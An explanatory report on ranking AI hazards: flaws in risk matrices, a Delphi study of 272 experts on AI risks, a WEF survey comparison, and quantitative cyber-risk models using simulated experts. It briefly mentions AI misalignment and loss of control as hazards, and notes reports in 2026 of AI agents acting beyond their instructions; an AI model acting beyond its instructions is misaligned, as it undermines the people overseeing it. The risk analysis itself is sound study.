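Hazard B ranks last even though its expected harm is more than twice that of the other two hazards combined. Hazard C ranks above B with about a tenth of B's expected harm.

No one made a mistake in filling in the table. Every hazard is in the right band and every product is correct.

### Why the largest risk came last

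*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the standard account of these failures. Cox noted that matrices had spread through fields from terrorism to highway construction with little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. He examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

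One reason is that each cell covers a wide range. Hazard A's cell holds any hazard with a 25 to 100% chance of a loss of $10bn to $100bn, so its expected harm could be anywhere from $2.5bn to $100bn. The range for Hazard C's cell is $0.5bn to $25bn. Hazard B's cell starts at $2bn and has no upper limit, because the top severity band is open. The three ranges overlap between $2.5bn and $25bn, so someone who knew only the cells could not tell which hazard was largest. The open band is a particular problem for AI, because an attack that kills 1,100 people and one that kills a million both score 5 on the register's scale.

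Multiplying the scores adds another error. The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal, so they give an order but don't measure how far apart things are. Hazard A is 37.5 times as likely as Hazard B, but their likelihood scores, 5 and 2, differ by a factor of only 2.5. Hazard B is a hundred times as costly, but the severity scores differ by a factor of only 1.67. Both gaps shrink, but the larger one shrinks more, enough to reverse the ranking. Multiplying also reduces the 25 cells to 14 possible scores.

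In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) showed how arbitrary the result can be in the oil and gas industry. They noted that some matrices number the bands upwards and others downwards, and that this choice can change the ranking. If 1 is the most likely and the most severe band, so that a lower product means a more urgent hazard, Hazard A scores 1 × 3 = 3, Hazard B scores 4 × 1 = 4 and Hazard C scores 2 × 3 = 6. Hazard B now ranks above Hazard C, although no estimate has changed.

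Averaging the scores causes a similar problem. For security reasons, the UK government groups some sensitive risks, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, into a single point on the register's matrix, placed at the average of their scores. A risk costing £5m scores 1 and a risk costing £50bn scores 5. Their average score is 3, which represents hundreds of millions of pounds, but their average cost is about £25bn.

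The ranking also depends on the assessment period. Over one year, the scores of A, C and B are 15, 12 and 10. Over two years, B's chance rises to 1.6%, which moves it up a band and raises its score to 3 × 5 = 15, level with A. Over five years, C's chance reaches 27%, which moves it into the top band too, and all three hazards tie at 15.

Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards whose likelihood and severity pull in opposite directions. Take a matrix with only two bands on each axis, where both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. A hazard in the lower band on both axes rates "low", a hazard in the upper band on one axis "medium", and a hazard in the upper band on both "high". Suppose that severe hazards are always rarer, so that likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity. Three hazards on that line could look like this:

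| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The hazard with the low rating is the largest. Every hazard on the line that is rated low has a product of likelihood and severity of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a smaller one. A manager who worked through the medium risks first would get every comparison between the two groups wrong, and would do better choosing at random. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI hazards tend to follow this pattern, with frequent fraud and small intrusions at one end and rare catastrophes at the other. The pattern doesn't make every matrix fail this completely, but it is when an assessor should trust the ratings least.

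Cox also argued that for a risk matrix to be minimally consistent, every hazard with the top rating should have a larger expected harm than every hazard with the lowest rating. No cell in the lowest likelihood column can therefore carry the top rating. Likelihoods in that column go down to zero, so it can include a hazard with a one-in-a-billion chance, whose expected harm may be smaller than that of a hazard in the lowest-rated cell. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) gives an introduction for project managers.

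For rare catastrophes this rule is uncomfortable. An engineered pandemic with a 0.1% chance per year and a loss of $100tn has an expected harm of $100bn a year, about seven times that of Hazards A, B and C combined. It belongs in the register's lowest likelihood column. A matrix that gives that cell the top rating breaks Cox's rule, and a matrix that gives it less will underrate this hazard. The cell holds both kinds of hazard, so no rating is right for all of them. (When the loss has no clear upper limit, the average itself can become unstable, which is a problem for more than matrices.)

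### Matrices in use

Cox's proofs about the grid rest on the assumption that assessors put each hazard in the right cell. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied how assessors rate hazards of leisure and travel, which are far more familiar than anything in this report. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings. The differences stayed large even after the assessors had spent a long time reflecting and learning, and Ball and Watt traced them to differences in worldview and belief that the assessors seldom stated. Assessors also disagree partly because a hazard has many possible outcomes. One person rating a swimming trip might think of a cut foot, while another thinks of a drowning. The register's written scenarios should reduce this kind of disagreement.

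Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 petroleum industry papers that used or recommended risk matrices. The papers presented matrices as best practice and did not discuss alternatives. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects examples of matrix errors, including Cox's example of two environmental hazards ranked in the wrong order under an American military standard. It argues for quantitative methods based on attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take. Such collections show that these errors happen but not how often, because people who look for bad matrices will find them.

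Sutherland, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman (2022), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve their Use*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. They randomly assigned participants to receive information about risks as text or in a matrix. The matrices differed in their labels, in the shape of their cells and in whether the details of each band were on the axes or in a separate key.

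The matrix was not always better than plain text. When the underlying scale was non-linear, as the register's is, participants understood it better if the labels grew in the same way, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. There was weaker evidence for cells that grow in size and for details on the axes. Participants preferred reducing impact to reducing likelihood whichever design they saw, so the experiments give little reason to expect a clearer matrix to improve decisions.

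The colours on a risk matrix can distort choices. *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?* (Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman, 2023) reports two randomised studies in which participants chose between risk reductions or stated how much they would pay for them. The researchers expected people to overvalue a reduction that moves a risk across a colour boundary, say from red to amber, compared with an equal reduction within one colour. They found preliminary evidence for this, and the effect was stronger, or present only, among people who were good with numbers. They suggest leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people without bias. The finding matters for AI companies because their engineers are numerate and their policies often depend on whether a risk has crossed a threshold.

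### The case for using one anyway

Practitioners know most of these objections and keep using matrices. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says that a matrix gives some consistency in setting priorities, keeps a workshop on track, directs decision-makers to the highest risks and presents complex data concisely. He accepts that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings with it. The benefits he lists do more for the meeting than for the accuracy of the ranking, but they have some value, because a committee that never finishes its expected-harm model has no ranking.

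A matrix also lets people compare hazards whose harms are measured in different units. The register lists floods, cyberattacks, animal diseases and a nuclear accident abroad on one page. An expected-harm estimate would first have to convert injuries, public outrage and damaged international relations into money. The matrix makes the conversion too, as the exchange rate between deaths and pounds showed, but the officials need only agree on a rough band for each dimension.

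In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies*, a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended that AI companies use matrices to evaluate risks that other methods have already identified and analysed. They warned that the techniques they reviewed would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but said companies should not skip them for that reason. Their recommendation is easier to defend than the way many organisations use matrices. After a proper analysis, a matrix displays estimates that already exist. Problems arise when the matrix replaces the analysis and people record only the cell.

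A risk matrix can also work as a first sort if the assessor sends every hazard in the top severity band for fuller analysis, whatever its likelihood. Hazard B then gets a proper estimate, and the reversed ranking does much less damage.

### Repairing the matrix

The simplest fix is to add the scores. The register's bands are logarithmic, with each step up in likelihood multiplying the chance by about five and each step up in cost multiplying the loss by ten. Multiplying the chance by the loss therefore corresponds to adding their scores, and multiplying the scores has no meaning. The sums are 8 for Hazard A and 7 each for Hazards B and C, so B now ties with C but still ranks below A.

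The sum is still crude, because a step in loss is worth more than a step in likelihood. Weighting each step by the logarithm of its factor (0.7 for five, 1 for ten) gives:

- Hazard A: 5 × 0.7 + 3 = 6.5
- Hazard B: 2 × 0.7 + 5 = 6.4
- Hazard C: 4 × 0.7 + 3 = 5.8

Hazard A stays just ahead of B because A's 30% likelihood is near the bottom of the top band, while B's 0.8% is near the top of its own. Better arithmetic can't correct for this, because a band doesn't show where within it a likelihood falls.

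The assessor can recover it by plotting each hazard's estimated chance and loss on logarithmic axes. Hazards with the same expected harm then lie on the same diagonal line, and a hazard on a higher line is a larger risk. B is on a higher line than A, and A is on a higher line than C. This needs no new data, since the assessor had a number in mind before choosing a band.

A single point makes an estimate look more precise than it is, so each hazard should also have a line showing the range of its estimate. Suppose the losses are fixed and the assessor is fairly sure of Hazard A's likelihood, less sure of C's, and very unsure of B's, which could be four times higher or lower. These ranges are invented, like the rest of the example.

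| | Chance in a year, with range | Expected harm per year, with range |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard B | 0.8% (0.2–3.2%) | $9.6bn ($2.4bn–$38.4bn) |
| Hazard A | 30% (20–45%) | $3.6bn ($2.4bn–$5.4bn) |
| Hazard C | 6% (3–12%) | $0.9bn ($0.45bn–$1.8bn) |

Hazard C now ranks last, even allowing for the uncertainty in the table. Hazard B has the highest central estimate, but A's whole range lies inside B's, so the chart doesn't show which of them is larger.

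The cells in the UK government's 2025 risk matrix get larger from the bottom left to the top right because the scales are logarithmic. Each score has a confidence rating that takes account of the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it. The page for each risk also shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point. The national matrix, where readers compare the risks, shows only numbered entries, without these lines. Adding them would make the matrix harder to read and would show that many neighbouring risks can't be told apart.

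In the example, B is a larger risk than A if B's chance is above 0.3% a year. The matrix had a single band for everything from 0.2% to 1%, so a score in that band could not show which hazard was the larger risk. Ranking them requires an estimate precise enough to tell 0.3% from 0.8% for an event that has never happened.

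## Asking experts for probabilities and severities

An assessor usually has to get a likelihood like Hazard B's from people who understand the hazard. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this. It is structured because experts in an open discussion tend to drift towards the view of whoever is most senior or speaks first.

### How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer tested in a 1963 paper, collects judgements in repeated anonymous rounds. Each expert first answers the questions alone and writes down reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and each expert can change their answers. They repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle.

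Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to high-status experts or conform to the group. The written reasons reveal disagreements that come from different definitions. Suppose one expert puts the chance of "a major AI-enabled cyberattack" at 2% and another puts it at 30%. Their reasons show that the first imagined a national blackout and the second a ransomware attack on a single large company. Once both estimate the chance of a blackout, their answers may be 2% and 4%. If their answers still differ by a factor of fifteen, they disagree about the risk itself, and their reasons show why.

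The method can't supply evidence that nobody has or correct an error that the whole panel shares. If everyone joined because they were already worried, three rounds will bring their estimates closer together around a number that is too high.

### The 272-expert study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. They rated the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

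The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Between rounds the researchers sent out histograms, the experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. They also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a number unchanged.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with Queensland, has published the question. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to estimate how likely each level was to occur from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. The rubric defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, rights, democracy and privacy. The table shows two of the ten.

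| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1m |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1m–$100m |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m–$10bn |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100bn–$10tn or more |

Experts gave their estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

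The researchers calculated two measures from the points. The chance of catastrophe is the average number of points on level 5. Mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points. An expert who allocates 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points, from negligible to catastrophic, gives a mean severity of 3.5. An expert who allocates 0, 10, 40, 40 and 10 gives the same mean severity but thinks catastrophe is half as likely.

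That difference matters far more for expected harm than the mean does. If a typical severe loss is $1bn and a typical catastrophic one is $1tn, the two experts' answers imply expected losses of about $200bn and $100bn, nearly all from level 5. Mean severity doesn't show this because it averages the labels 1 to 5, the same mistake as averaging scores on a risk matrix.

### The top five, and how the order changes

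| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

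"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. "False information" covers AI systems that mislead people by accident, while deliberate propaganda belongs to a separate category.

The top five categories by mean severity are only 0.05 points apart. They differ more on the chance of catastrophe, where the experts' estimate for false information is only about 60% of their estimate for dangerous capabilities. False information ranks seventh at best on this measure, because the experts also gave higher chances to governance failure (about 14%) and to AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones (about 17%). A funder who backed the top five by mean severity would pay for work on false information but not on misalignment, the category closest to loss of control.

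Even the ranking for catastrophe is uncertain, because the interval for weapons and cyberattacks contains the central estimates for dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and competitive dynamics. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't cover errors that all the experts share. Different groups also rated each risk, so differences between risks may partly reflect differences between the groups.

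The researchers did not require consensus on severity because they judged the usual consensus rules unsuitable for probability distributions. They report that experts differed sharply over how many points to assign to catastrophe. The ranking averages these differing estimates.

### What mitigation does to the scores

With pragmatic mitigations assumed, the mean severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment, which ended at 9%. That chance stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Environmental harm tied for the highest chance, at 12%, although it is not in the top five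 on severity.

The researchers warn against reading a large fall as a sign of tractability, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall and mitigation of some risks may already be under way. Their study design can't distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing proportional falls removes some of the effect of the starting point. The estimated chance of catastrophe falls by nearly three fifths for competitive dynamics and about two fifths for power centralisation, although the two started close together. The experts' comments are consistent with this difference. One thought that developers could quite easily make the race less intense, for example by forming a mutual insurance company and policing each other through it. Another called power centralisation stubborn because the firms that build AI are also best placed to profit from it.

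This is still only a hint. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short so that experts would not fix on a figure such as a share of GDP, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask what the measures would cost, which is needed to calculate tractability. One participant wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of subtracting a round number like 5 or 10.

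### What experts say worries them most

The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five on severity but not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth on severity.

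Part of the gap comes from who answered, since everyone could choose any risk here, including risks they knew only from the news. The comments also show that some experts were weighing tractability and neglectedness, as ITN scoring does. One left out risks that were probable but likely to be brought under control soon, and chose those that would be hard to reverse. Another picked the loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years". Others presumably named whatever they thought would do the most damage, so a share of "top concerns" doesn't measure importance alone.

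### What counted as a catastrophe

MIT FutureTech instructed experts to rate severity by the highest level that any of the ten kinds of harm reached. The 21% chance of catastrophe therefore includes outcomes with fewer than a million deaths, since a financial loss of $100bn or a "global democratic collapse" was enough. The panel gave no separate figure for deaths.

A threshold of $100bn over five years is $20bn a year, so if cybercrime costs about $500bn a year, AI would need to account for only 4% of it. The researchers first set the threshold at $10bn but raised it after pilot tests because some risks already exceeded it. Several participants wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks or scams had passed the higher threshold too. On their reading, the answer should be close to 100%, so the 21% average probably combines answers from people who added up five years of ordinary crime and people who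 pictured one enormous attack.

Experts also disagreed about whether to subtract AI's benefits, or the harm that would happen without AI, when scoring severity. One calculated that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers who had each earned $100,000 would count as a catastrophe, even if AI left society better off overall. Another asked whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The wording of the question didn't settle this, so the scores can't be read as marginal risk.

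Raising the threshold left a gap in the scale. Severe losses end at $10bn and catastrophic ones begin at $100bn, so Hazards A and C, at $12bn and $15bn, have no level. The anchors also imply odd exchange rates between human and financial losses. The severe level starts at 100 casualties or $100m, which is $1m per casualty, while the catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100bn, which is $100,000 per death. The researchers concede that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

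*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's summary of its study, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is persuasive if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less so if it is $100bn of losses spread across the world economy. The paper is more careful, describing the probabilities as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a reference level with no special status.

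### Categories that overlap

Suppose a rushed release, in a country with weak AI rules, gives a terrorist group a model that helps it make a pathogen. The outbreak could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and governance failure. The last two are causes of harm more than kinds of harm, and one expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe for that reason.

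The 24 figures therefore can't be combined into one. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), includes this warning. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a single event would set off all the risks, that chance would be no higher than the largest figure, 21.5%. The experts did not estimate where between these extremes the actual chance falls.

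The categories also limit the study's use for assessing the four hazards. Biological weapons and cyber offence share one category, so the panel never ranked them against each other. Persuasion is spread over dangerous capabilities, disinformation and influence, and fraud.

### Are the experts any good at this?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody has for AI catastrophes, but the panel's figures will be partly checkable in 2030. The expected number of categories that reach catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The reported figures add up to at least 2.5 of the 24 categories. If none has reached catastrophe by 2030, the panel was probably too pessimistic, unless governments and companies did much more than business as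 usual.

The panel's estimates may skew high. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them took part. About 109 others came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each participant rated the risks they specialise in. Only nine said they worked at frontier AI companies.

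Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. The study cites a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, compared with its own 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long-run contest on threats to humanity, counted only events that kill 800 million people, 800 times the study's threshold for deaths, and did not count financial losses. Its probabilities should be lower, because such events are much rarer. The researchers also say their figures are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, citing a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200bn in losses. That is weak agreement, since 2% and 20% would qualify.

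Definitions don't account for the whole gap. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give significantly higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good prediction records. This disagreement doesn't show which group is right. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that were settled, and that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events. The researchers chose specialists because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a reasonable basis for ranking the risks, but a weaker defence of the percentages.

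Exaggeration distorts a ranking less than it distorts a probability, because the order would stay the same if every expert doubled every figure. But different specialists rated each risk, so a risk could rank first only because its specialists are the most worried. Asking one group of generalists to rate all 24 risks as well would show how much the order depends on this. Asking again soon would also help, since the panel finished before the summer of 2026, when several companies reported AI agents acting beyond their instructions.

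### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 global risks, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The Forum used 1,302 responses collected between August and September 2025 from business, universities, governments and other organisations. Respondents scored the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum took a simple average of the scores. The Forum didn't ask respondents for the probability of each risk.

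| Hazard | Nearest category in the 272-expert study | Nearest category in the Forum's survey | Forum rank, 2 years | Forum rank, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons uplift | Weapons and cyberattacks | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Cyber offence | Weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Persuasion | Disinformation and influence | Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
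| Loss of control | AI misalignment | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons rank 28th over two years, well below pollution at 9th. Presumably few people think a nuclear attack would do less damage than two years of pollution, so respondents were probably discounting for how unlikely an attack is. The phrase "likely impact" encourages this reading, but others could read it as asking how bad the event would be if it happened, and the average mixes the two. The Delphi study avoids this problem by asking respondents to assign points to each level of harm.

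Adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th over two years and 5th over the longer horizon, the largest climb of any risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see these outcomes as distant, or as part of nearer risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. If respondents counted some of AI's harm under those nearer risks, the low two-year rank is weak evidence about how much harm they expect from AI. The AI category also covers much more than loss of control.

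The answer also depends on who is asked. The Forum weights all respondents equally, and 38% came from business and 10% from government. It also surveyed more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, who each chose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked first in Germany and Kuwait but outside the top five in France, Italy and Japan. The Forum's rankings are a fair guide to what leaders will want to discuss, but not a good measure of expected harm.

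### What to ask of an elicited score

Suppose an assessor asks ten experts for the chance that Hazard B happens within five years. Seven say 1% and three say 11%. The mean is 4%, about 0.8% a year, which gives an expected harm of $9.6bn and ranks B above A, at $3.6bn. The median is 1%, about 0.2% a year, which gives $2.4bn and ranks B below A.

If the assessor trusts all ten equally, the mean is the right figure for expected harm, because the median ignores how high the three dissenters went. But those three people then decide the ranking, so their reasons deserve a close reading. The assessor should have answers to these questions before using either number:

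- What had to happen for the event to count, over what period, and could a slow build-up of small losses qualify?
- Did the experts assume safeguards, and were they estimating all the harm or only what AI adds?
- Who chose the experts, who declined, and did the same people rate every hazard on the list?
- How far apart were the answers, and did people who changed their minds give a reason?
- Have the same experts, or others chosen in the same way, made forecasts that have since been settled?
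- Does the ranking survive a switch from the mean to the median, or from severity to the chance of catastrophe?

If the ranking of A and B changes on the last question, they are best listed as tied, with the ten answers printed beside them.

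## Calculating expected harm for AI-enabled cyberattacks

An expert who gives one probability for a costly cyberattack has to guess how many groups will try, how often they will succeed and what a success will cost. Those guesses are easier to make separately. Assessors can divide cybercrime into attack routes, each with one kind of attacker, target and method, and multiply three numbers for each route:

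expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *H*

*N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the average harm per success. *N* × *P* is the expected number of successes a year. For crimes that succeed thousands of times a year, this is more useful than a likelihood, because the chance of at least one success is practically 100%. The formula also works for rare events. If groups attempt Hazard B twice in five years on average and succeed 2% of the time, its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.02 × $1.2tn, or $9.6bn a year, the same figure as before.

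The marginal risk from AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over the attack routes. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and take $100,000 per success, for a total of $50m. With AI they make 15,000 attempts and succeed 6% of the time, for a total of $90m, so AI adds $40m. The extra attempts alone would add $25m and the better success rate alone $10m. The remaining $5m comes from the better success rate on the extra attempts.

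### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

The arithmetic is easy, but most of the numbers are unknown. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps for estimating them:

1. Choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a method. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, so assessors keep the realistic ones that have a historical record and in which AI is likely to help.
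2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using past frequencies and case studies.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each factor. In practice this is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks that people can run on any model.
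5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly harm.

The second step calculates the attacker's overall chance of success. If the attacker must pass every stage, this is the product of the chances at each stage. With three stages at 60%, 50% and 40%, the overall chance is 12%. If AI raises the last to 60%, the overall chance rises to 18%. If there are two independent ways through the same stage, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance of passing that stage is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the chance at any required stage stays close to zero, the overall chance does too, however much AI helps at other stages. This is one reason the method has not yet produced a number for biology.

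To test whether expert review would catch bad baseline figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to notice than plausible honest mistakes.

In the fifth step, experts suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and estimate what an attacker with full access to that model could do. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. An expert might estimate that an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at one stage without AI, 35% with a model that can solve only an easy task, and 60% with a model that can solve the hardest. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between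 them. They then discuss and revise their answers, as in a Delphi study.

The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain number from its range, multiplies the values, and collects the results into a distribution. Assessors can then say, for example, that there is a 10% chance of more than $1bn of damage in a year. Murray and colleagues take all the values in a draw from the same expert, so that they never multiply one person's guess about attackers by another's guess about damage.

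The ranges affect the average as well as the uncertainty. For factors with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the method uses a curve with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If the lowest value is 100, the best guess is 200 and the highest value is 1,500, the mean is 400, twice the best guess. Multiplying the best guesses would therefore underestimate the expected harm.

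The method's simplifications probably make its estimates too low. It treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier crimes attract more criminals. If AI doubles the success rate and that draws in twice as many attackers, the harm quadruples. The method also does not model rare, extreme losses separately.

### Nine cyber models and their simulated experts

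*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by the same group, applies the method to nine scenarios. It rates attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states). The last column gives the change from a world without AI to one in which attackers have unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected harm with AI |
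|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Rose the most |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Rose |
| Selling access to hacked networks | 2 | Rose |
| Flooding a company's services with traffic | 3 | Rose |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Rose |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Fell |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Rose |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Rose |
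| Espionage | 5 | Fell |

The researchers linked every factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The best models of the time solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then repeat the exercise after a discussion. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline, apparently without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

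For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

The human and simulated experts agreed on probabilities but not on expected harm. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these factors, the gap grew, and at some capability levels the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

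The simulated experts' uplift estimates also sometimes fell as the tasks got harder. This is a logical error, because the question assumed that a model that can solve a harder task can also solve the easier ones, so its uplift should never be smaller. The simulated experts' answers varied less than the humans' answers, which could mean that they agreed or that the five personas were too similar.

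AI appeared to reduce harm in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but part of that drop probably comes from the shape of the simulated experts' estimates. The simulated experts explained that current tools would cause friction for skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For example, take the baseline with low, best and high estimates of 100, 200 and 1,500 and a mean of 400. If a simulated expert answers 150, 250 and 400 for a world with AI, the best guess rises by a quarter but the mean falls to 258.

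In some scenarios AI increased expected harm mostly by adding attackers or attacks, and in others mostly by raising the chance of success or the damage. When the researchers assumed a model that solved every task on both benchmarks, expected harm rose well above the level for late 2025. They found no clear sign that AI would move ransomware groups from small companies to large ones, and mixed signs for infrastructure.

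Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers but think the models can help set priorities. As in the 272-expert study, a ranking is fair only if the same people score every item. Only the simulated experts scored all nine scenarios, so the ranking depends on how accurate their scores are.

The benchmarks also became outdated quickly. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues excluded it from their work. Once a model solves every task, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a much better one, and harm estimates based on it stop rising even if models keep improving.

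### The $500bn anchor

Murray and colleagues build their estimate for each scenario from its parts, whereas Anterola and colleagues divide the worldwide cost of cybercrime among ten attack routes. For that cost they use the $500bn a year mentioned earlier (range $100bn to $1tn), which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The figure includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

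Reported losses are much smaller. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6bn in 2024, about 3% of the anchor. That figure is a lower bound, because many victims never report a crime and the FBI receives reports from only part of the world. The anchor is the better estimate for expected harm, even with its tenfold interval. But the model uses it as the cost of cybercrime without AI, and it dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI. The model may therefore count some AI-enabled harm twice.

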